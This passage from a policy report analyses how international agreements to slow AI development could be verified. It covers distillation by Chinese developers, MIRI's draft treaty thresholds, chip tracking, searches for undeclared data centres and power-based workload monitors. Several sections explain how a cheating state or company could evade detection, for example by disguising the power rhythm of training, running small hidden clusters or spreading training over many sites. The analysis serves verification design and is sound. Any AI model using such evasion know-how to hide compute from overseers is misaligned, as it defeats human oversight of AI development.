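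Qian also quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them "breathing room". By contrast, Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes any slowdown because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead.

Fast copying thus seems to defeat a slowdown by using up both the verifier's time and the leader's willingness to wait. But the calculation about the lead assumes that Chinese developers would keep improving at their normal pace after the Americans slowed down, and much of the debate is about whether they could.

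### How much followers depend on leaders

Some experts compare Chinese AI companies to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but can never overtake it, the Hindustan Times reports. Leading developers teach their models new skills mainly by reinforcement learning, which takes many attempts for every success. A company that distills those models can train on the successes alone. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. If the leaders stopped finding new solutions, followers would have to pay for the many attempts needed to find them.

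The leading AI companies also show others which directions are worth pursuing. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to measure this dependence. ChinaTalk considers IFP's work the best on the question and explains its reasoning. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that copying shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the one that Epoch measures.

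Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, these figures imply that each is worth roughly three and a quarter months. Recovering 6.5 months through distillation is then equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of the ways followers learn from leaders. It concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans, and that the United States could therefore slow down somewhat without an agreement with China. In its view, limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while delayed releases would probably preserve the lead and might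 widen it.

Epoch AI reached a compatible result using a different approach. It considered three ways that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference. They could invent better methods, but the leaders can run more experiments and probably employ the best researchers. They could reproduce the leaders' inventions, but the leaders can also borrow from them. Training on the leaders' outputs looked most useful, because it helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute needed severalfold but not tenfold, except for a developer that wants only a few narrow skills.

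### Testing the estimates

The result is sensitive to the compute ratio. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. At the exchange rate above, that is worth a lead of about 10 months. If the measured lag is seven months, copying accounts for only the difference of about three months, less than half of IFP's figure. Parrack still thinks the United States has room to slow down, because he expects compute to matter more as AI improves. A company with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

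Public release dates may also understate the American lead, because companies hold some models back. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of seven to allow for this. If the real lead is nine months and the difference in compute accounts for a lag of 13, copying recovers only four. ChinaTalk suspects that copying can be worth more than 6.5 months, but with a nine-month lead, that would require Chinese developers working alone to be more than 15 months behind. ChinaTalk's own estimate of that lag, 13 to 14 months, doesn't include the extra two.

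There is little direct evidence on distillation. In the DeepSeek experiments that Epoch AI examined, distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of several on a set of science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a set of mathematics problems, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. Another model, Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. IFP also relied on DeepSeek's experiments, so its agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

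Studies of how quickly compute needs fall offer a partly separate check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves every two to three months. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need four halvings to catch up, which would take about 8 to 12 months. That is somewhat less than IFP's 13 months, as one would expect if some of the efficiency gains came from copying.

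Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation helps a developer catch up faster, but calls the impact of the first three distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed "very mixed". Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that large Chinese technology companies need distillation much less than independent laboratories because they have more of their own data. As evidence, it cited Anthropic not having caught any of these large companies distilling, but Alibaba has since been accused of it.

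ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distill other developers' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He said distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to get ahead. This supports both parts of the water-skier comparison, but it is one company's account of its own performance. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, so the July announcement may have changed little.

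Anthropic's new defences against distillation are now a larger test. The company says they have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow from about half a year towards 13 months. The nine-month forecast that Ahmed reported in November is consistent with such an increase. But the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in the same period, so a longer lag would not by itself show that reduced distillation was the cause.

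### Which slowdowns the argument covers

The argument that followers depend on leaders is strongest when leaders keep working at the same pace but release their models later. If the weights are secure, followers then have less to learn from, which gives a verifier more time.

A pause in training is different because followers can keep learning from the models already on sale until they catch up. On IFP's figures, Chinese companies working alone would be 13 months behind the Americans, so they would catch up within 13 months of a pause. They might take as little as 6.5 months if they kept learning as much from the existing models as before. If American progress slowed to half speed instead of stopping, these times would be 26 and 13 months. Chinese dependence on American models could therefore double the length of a slowdown that a nervous government would accept, but the followers would still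 eventually pass a leader that had stopped.

*America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, predicts that China will reach advanced AI within a few years whatever the United States does. This is compatible with everything above, since the estimates of dependence concern months, but it counts against any plan that relies on dependence to hold China back indefinitely.

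The exchange rate between compute and lead time gives a rough idea of how much a cap on compute would reduce the American lead. If American companies gave up half their compute and Chinese companies gave up none, the lead would eventually shrink by a little over three months. If American companies gave up three-quarters, it would shrink by 6.5 months, about as much as the whole measured lead. Parrack also raises the possibility that China could pool its companies' compute while the United States could not, which would make the American compute advantage smaller than national totals suggest.

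Limits on automated AI research are the hardest to assess. AI Under Heaven warns that if Chinese developers distilled a system capable of recursive self-improvement, they would never need to copy an American model again. Chinese researchers cited by the Hindustan Times suggest that self-improvement may require sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. Neither claim has much evidence. The first is still a serious concern because, according to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers appear to have learned most from American models in agentic programming, the skill most useful for automating research.

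Dependence does not lengthen the time margin after a leader breaks the agreement, because L measures how fast others can copy an existing capability, and the evidence for dependence is evidence that they copy well. Dependence helps the verifier more when a follower cheats. A follower can use distillation to approach the best available model, but to go well beyond it in secret, the follower would have to do the research and pay for the compute itself. That takes longer and uses more chips, which gives inspectors more to find.

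## Writing limits that cover copying as well as training

Inspectors can find a violation only if it leaves a trace they can observe. The parties to a treaty forbidding "dangerous AI" couldn't check one another until they agreed on what to look for, such as a number of chips, a training log, a test score or a file on a public website. Copying a model leaves much smaller traces than building one, so an agreement that covers only large training runs can miss most of the ways models spread.

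| What the agreement limits | What a violation leaves behind | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, electricity use, job logs | Small runs that start from an existing model |
| Post-training | Job logs and changed weights at declared sites | Runs on a few undeclared chips |
| Capability | Test results | Models that nobody submits for testing |
| Research methods | Training code, publications, what staff tell interviewers | A few people working on ordinary computers |
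| Release | Public downloads, paid access | Models that a company uses only internally |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) focus on pre-training because its scale sometimes indicates how risky a model is and because existing regulations use compute thresholds. But they expect much of the danger to come from post-training and from running existing models. They also expect dangerous training runs to need less and less compute. Training compute is therefore only a rough measure of the dangers governments fear.

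### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty text detailed enough to check clause by clause. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and describe their numbers as best guesses.

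Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models near the frontier in 2025 had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report its plans beforehand and give the coalition's technical staff access to its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

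The draft also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI, to be in a declared facility, and it gives governments 120 days to register these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

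The draft sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, mainly because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the 10²⁴ limit, many of them with published weights. The draft treats stopping people from using these models as infeasible and instead tries to prevent large modifications. It therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

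The hardware rule suits this cap less well than the main ban. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so an unregistered group could exceed the post-training cap long before it could train a forbidden model from scratch.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The strict caps in these proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Only MIRI's proposal includes a number for post-training.

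None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions distillation, but some cover it in part. The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, so training on another model's outputs counts towards the thresholds. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft treats data generation as a method of building frontier models, so the technical staff could leave distillation off the list, and inspectors with access to the training data could look for another model's outputs. The articles on research also restrict training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but distillation is already a standard technique, so in practice the draft covers it only when it takes more than 10²² FLOP.

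### The compute cost of distillation

A standard approximation gives the compute for a training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter (weight), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

Take a student model with 32 billion parameters. This is a realistic size, since the newsletter Ahead of AI reports that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into existing models of between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. CNAS cites an estimate by Epoch AI that R1's own fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens. Training the student on that much data takes

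6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is about an eighth of the amount at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could do it in just under a day.

Some distillers have collected far more data than this. Interconnects estimated that two of the Chinese companies Anthropic accused of distilling Claude took a combined 150 billion to 400 billion tokens from it, with MiniMax taking most of them. The estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

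| Student's parameters | Tokens | Compute | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 6.4 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed |
| 32 billion | 150 billion | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
| 32 billion | 400 billion | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
| 70 billion | 400 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden as post-training |

These figures assume that the student uses all its parameters for every token and reads the data once. Developers often go through fine-tuning data several times, but the smallest run would need more than eight passes to reach the monitoring threshold. The figures for the larger runs also assume that one developer has all the data and finds all of it useful. Interconnects calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" and points out that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse.

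The calculation also leaves out the student's pre-training, which takes by far the most compute. Pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the MIRI limit. A developer who downloads an existing model skips pre-training, so the ban would stop people from making new base models of this kind but not from improving the ones already in circulation.

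The draft's training thresholds also don't count the compute the teacher uses to produce its answers, which is inference run on the chips of the teacher's owner. CNAS describes another method, in which the teacher grades the student's attempts at difficult tasks. The student must generate those attempts itself, which can take much more compute than imitating finished answers.

Developers run many experiments before the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI examined three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used a minority of their research and development compute. A limit on individual training runs could miss most of that work. The MIRI draft covers some of it by counting large-scale searches for the best training settings as training runs.

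### When the gap matters

Under a complete halt, distillation can bring weaker models closer to the best existing ones, but nobody is allowed to train a stronger model to distill from. The MIRI draft can therefore allow some small-scale distillation. Distillation is a bigger problem under an agreement that lets the leading companies continue at a slower pace, because followers can copy each new model with training runs too small to exceed a compute cap.

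Such a cap would also affect companies unequally. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. An agreement that limited large training runs but ignored distillation would restrict Anthropic's main advantage while still letting its competitors use one of their cheapest ways of catching up.

A company could also distill a model of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos showing that a developer could train a teacher model above a threshold, never deploy it, and sell a distilled model that falls below the threshold. A rule that applied only to models on sale would not cover the teacher. The MIRI draft forbids training the teacher, so inspectors could find a violation even if the company never sold it.

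### How a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold in a year, then one year after signing, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signing. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow developers to train an equally good model from scratch.

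Scher and colleagues take this threefold figure from a 2024 study of past progress in language models. MIRI separately estimates a halving every two to three months for developers catching up with an existing capability, which equals 16-fold to 64-fold a year. The sixfold row below is only an intermediate case.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys after a year, in FLOP at signing | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP buys what 10²⁶ did | Cluster that matches 16 H100s after a year |
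|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 5.3 H100s |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years | 2.7 H100s |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 years | 1 H100 |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 years | 0.3 H100s |

The faster estimate is probably closer to what a verifier needs, because it concerns the cost of reaching a capability that someone else already has. It may also include savings from distillation, which would shrink if the leaders stopped releasing new models. Both estimates come from a period when researchers were free to look for more efficient methods.

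The last column shows why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as compute. Even at the threefold rate, after three years a single H100 could do more than 16 could at signing. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Their draft therefore restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for training, though how inspectors might check this is a separate problem. They accept that some progress would continue anyway.

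A single discovery could reduce the compute needed with less warning than a steady trend would give. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a threshold obsolete before negotiators met to revise it.

The European Union's AI Act already has this problem. It uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to help identify models that pose a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Alexander's argument that this threshold is "structurally obsolete" because developers can now make open-weight models with strong reasoning abilities with a fraction of the compute previously needed.

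### Lowering the thresholds

One remedy is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical staff test models from permitted training runs to learn how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. If waiting would be dangerous, their director can change a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs approval from the coalition's governing council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore end an emergency reduction by withholding its approval.

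Negotiators could reverse this default, for example by having the threshold fall to a third of its previous level every year unless both governments voted to keep it. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the other instead of refusing to act. But a fixed schedule would still be too slow if methods improved 16-fold in a year, and it could not adjust to a sudden breakthrough.

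Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first, since small facilities look much like ordinary buildings. Monitoring the chips in declared facilities would still work at lower thresholds, but it would become more expensive as more groups became capable of breaking the agreement.

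Lowering the monitoring threshold would also affect ordinary researchers. If the coalition cut it to a third of its value each year, it would be 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP after two years. That is just low enough to cover the 6.4-billion-token distillation run in the example, but it would also cover a great deal of legitimate work. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a textbook on post-training, lists an open fine-tuning dataset of about 10 million tokens from 2023 and one of about 10 billion from 2025. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the 2025 dataset would take 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a university group would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run in person. In a study quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Puri likewise warns that simply lowering thresholds to block small dangerous models would "significantly disrupt" many harmless academic and business uses.

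### Capping post-training separately

A post-training cap is better suited to limiting distillation because it can be much lower than the cap on training a model from scratch. But it depends on a clear distinction between post-training and training from scratch. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* reports that developers mainly use distilled data in fine-tuning and in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and describes separating these two stages as unhelpful.

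The MIRI draft limits mid-training on a teacher's outputs to 10²⁴ FLOP if it counts as pre-training and 10²³ FLOP if it counts as post-training. For older models, the draft avoids the problem by treating all further training as post-training. Its definition of the post-training cap also covers new models, although the accompanying commentary describes the cap as meant for models that predate the agreement. Negotiators would have to settle which reading applies and whether several runs on the same model count together.

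The cap would affect far more than copying. SemiAnalysis expects post-training to take up more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026. The MIRI draft allows inference on existing models, so ordinary users could keep their current AI services, but they would give up most improvements. The draft permits exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but inspectors would have to judge each one, because a developer might describe general training as medical research.

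### Testing what a model can do

With a capability limit, verifiers don't need to know how a developer made a model. A test can reveal that a distilled model is able to carry out a dangerous task, whether its training took 10²¹ FLOP or 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that compute limits will need continual adjustment and, eventually, support from tests of models' capabilities or outputs.

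Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they mainly limit compute and use capability limits as a supplement. Under their draft, the technical staff can pause an approved training run if the model shows worrying capabilities. But a test can detect a capability only after it has begun to appear, and by then the weights exist and someone could steal them. Someone might also discover a way of prompting the model that makes it perform much better than it did in the test.

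Tests are most useful when combined with a compute threshold. Small runs could go ahead without prior approval, but a developer would have to submit the resulting model for testing before selling it or publishing its weights. Most academic experiments would then avoid inspection, while many distilled models would be tested before they spread. A developer who kept the model secret would escape the test, so the rule would still depend on finding undeclared work. Small developers would also need cheap, standard tests, or the cost could keep them from releasing anything.

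### Limiting sale and release

Governments can also limit access to the models being copied. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could bar countries outside the agreement from using its members' models over the internet. This would reduce distillation by outsiders, but companies in member countries would keep their access, including Chinese companies under the MIRI plan. It would also deprive customers in the excluded countries of a useful service.

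A ban on distillation would restrict many legitimate developers. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image model into smaller ones, and OpenAI, which sells tools that let business customers make specialised models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. An agreement could allow distillation whenever the original model's owner consents, but that would protect the owner's business more than it would slow the spread of capabilities, because a distilled model is equally capable with or without permission.

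Publishing weights is easy to detect but impossible to undo, so a useful limit has to require approval before release. No article in the MIRI draft specifically restricts publishing weights. An appendix does suggest that the United States and China work on common standards for open models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

Developers of open models would bear much of the burden of such a rule. A closed company could keep selling access to a model that an open developer was forbidden to publish, and researchers who now download models to study or adapt them would depend on that company's terms. Open developers could also object that a limit in one country achieves little if someone abroad publishes a similar model a few months later, which is a good reason to make the rule international. The objection about unequal treatment is harder to answer,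 because a closed company can withdraw a model or strengthen its safeguards after a problem appears, and an open developer cannot.

A narrower rule would let developers publish any model no more capable than those already available for download. Researchers would lose little at first, and verifiers could compare each new model with the existing ones on the same tests. But if closed models kept improving, the best open models would fall further behind, and people would have more reason to steal or distill the closed ones.

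## Counting chips and checking what they run

Almost any limit on AI development restricts what people do with chips, so a verifier needs to know where the chips are and what they are running. Chips are easier to keep track of than models because nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file of weights. A government that wants more chips must buy them or build a factory to make them, and very few companies know how to build such a factory.

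### Following chips from the factory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and it dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore register every new AI chip and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Governments could stop production if the tracking broke down. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

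Inspectors can use production records to count chips at any scale, down to a single chip. They would mostly need help from the countries that host the factories rather than from the country under inspection. China is the exception because it is building its own chip industry. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too, or their count would miss a growing number of chips.

For chips already in use, a verifier has to rely on sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. But a verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where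 it is. The data centres Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for large data centres.

A million untracked chips would be about 5% of the world's stock. If that stock doubled and inspectors tracked every new chip, the untracked share would fall to 2.5%. But the untracked chips would become more useful as developers learned to train equally good models with less compute, so a verifier couldn't just wait for them to become obsolete.

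### Registering, counting and locating chips

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an unregistered cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would break the agreement once the registration period had ended, whatever it was running. Inspectors who found one would not have to prove that it had trained a forbidden model, which saves time when the diffusion lag is only a few months.

Inspectors can check a registered site by looking at a random sample of its chips. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips but has moved 5% of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the company has moved only 1%, they need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Either check might take a few days. This method cannot reveal chips that the company never declared, and it requires the host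 state to let inspectors in.

American officials have already done such inspections abroad. Commerce Department agents and Singapore police made on-site checks of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A verifier in a hostile country could not count on help from the local police.

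Location checks could cover the time between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a question that can be answered only with the secret key built into that chip, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check can show that a chip is still in the same region, but not in the same building. It works for single chips as long as the owner keeps them connected, and a chip that stops answering gives inspectors a reason to visit. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations.

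### Searching for undeclared data centres

Customs data can show which countries to search. After the United States began restricting chip sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of America's most advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Trade statistics reveal a shift of many thousands of chips, but a few dozen would go unnoticed among ordinary shipments. The verifier also needs the trading countries to share and check their records. Singapore and Malaysia have both been investigating whether servers or chips routed through Malaysia were sent on to destinations other than those declared.

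A verifier can look for the building by its cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers or chillers, but may occupy only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks unusual from above. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

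Koopmanschap and Barten use differences like these to estimate where each search method fails. They give sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power as a given mix of chips.

| Method | Where it stops working | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | In a similar range, though finer detail may help with smaller sites | Permission to fly over |
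| Electricity records | By 1,000, where the load resembles a large hospital's or a cold store's | Records from power companies |
| Intercepted network traffic | No estimate, and only a weak signal at best | Nothing |
| Vibration, sound and electromagnetic sensors | No estimate; useful for confirming a suspicion about a known site | Access to the surrounding area |
| Documents, informants and sales records | No sharp limit, but smaller sites leave fewer traces | Varies |

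Even for the larger sites, electricity records can point to the wrong buildings, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also use a lot of power day and night. Still, the records can narrow the search to a manageable list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese ones. Inspectors who visited five or six sites each working day could visit 1,325 in a year. Finding 100-kilowatt sites, which could each run 100 H100s, would be much harder, because millions of businesses in the United States alone use a similar amount of power.

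The 10,000 figure for satellites comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW, so its real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners in the study weren't trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

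### What a small hidden cluster could do

How much these search limits matter depends on which training runs the agreement forbids. The table gives the time each cluster would need to reach three totals if its chips ran at full theoretical speed. Real training runs often reach less than half that speed, in which case they would take more than twice as long.

| Cluster | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
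|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Hidden clusters of these sizes would be unlikely to break a ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, since even 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to complete such a run. But they could break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster a tenth the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect could complete a forbidden run in a few weeks, well within the shortest estimates of the diffusion lag. At that level, a verifier would depend on production records, registration and informants rather than on a search from outside.

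### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data. They can also divide the work among many small sites connected over the internet, though this is slower. The draft treaty already forbade unregistered training of this kind, but each site could be too small to require registration.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews published experiments on dispersed training and uses a new simulator to predict how well the technique would work at larger scales than anyone had tried. As a result, MIRI extended the duty to register to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. An unregistered site can now hold fewer chips, and MIRI calculates that someone evading the rule would need five times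 as many sites as before and spend nearly twice as much.

A secret network that could train a frontier-scale model would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI concludes that such a network is "highly unlikely" to stay secret, because a technician might report it or an inspection of one site might lead to the others. The argument is persuasive even if the simulator is off by a factor of two or three, since thousands of sites would still need many people who could reveal the network.

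MIRI also expects governments to have located nearly all existing chips by then. That is less certain, because public records leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and 20,000 sites with the power of 16 H100s each would need the equivalent of 320,000 H100s. The conclusion applies only to very large training runs. A small distillation run fits on one unregistered site, so a developer copying an existing model wouldn't need a network.

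### Measuring power use

Workload verification means checking that chips are running the computation their owner declared. One way is to measure how much electricity the chips use, which the verifier can do with its own meter, without trusting the owner's software.

In large training runs, all the chips calculate for a moment, exchange results and start again, usually about once a second. The data centre's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to detect the training rhythm with one meter for a whole building. The cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or fall behind, so they used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches for tracking a signal whose frequency drifts. When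 the owner did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms per building per day. Judging a whole day of readings together works much better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm every few years per building, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers found. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model, so a cheat with a fixed number of chips would take about two to four times as long, giving the verifier more time.

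All the power readings came from a computer model of a data centre, and nobody has yet confirmed the results in a real one. The method detects training by a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false alarm. The meters need to take only two readings a second, so they are simple enough to add to existing buildings.

Meters on individual chips give a clearer signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that earlier researchers trained software on examples of AI training and inference, and that it told the two apart with 97–98% accuracy. It did worse against some attempts at disguise, and in the worst case caught less than half of the hidden training. Kimpson's own method needs no examples of cheating. He clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was either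 running inference or idle, the two permitted states. Software then flagged any five-second stretch that differed too much from those recordings, and raised an alarm if it flagged three of five overlapping stretches.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 periods of training, the shortest about five seconds long, in ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large data centre would need a much stricter alarm rule, which might miss the shortest periods of training.

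The recordings of permitted work must also be complete and accurate. If one kind of permitted work is missing, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. If the recordings include some training, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor on known training. Kimpson found that such tests expose only some of these silent failures. He also used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

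Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a loose limit on the total amount of hidden computation, but that the limit becomes far tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

### Re-running declared work

A verifier can choose a random sample of declared inference tasks, rerun them with the same model and inputs, and compare the outputs. If 1% of the declared tasks are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The verifier therefore needs very little compute compared with the data centre it is checking.

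Two runs of the same program can give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated, because computers round off numbers as they calculate and the order of operations affects the rounding. A program that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 may get 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two it adds first. Auditors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which leaves some room to hide changes to the software or extra computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that common inference software gives exactly repeatable results in many cases, provided the auditor knows enough about how the original run was set up. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several types of Nvidia chip, so the auditor doesn't need identical hardware. Auditors can then use the rounding errors to identify which hardware and software produced an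 output.

This is a working prototype for inference, but checking training is harder. Jia and colleagues proposed making developers keep records that prove they trained a model in a particular way, and inspectors could compare these records with logs from a sample of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies this method as still needing research and development. To check either inference or training, the auditor needs access to the weights and some of the inputs, so the two sides must agree on a secure place to do the work.

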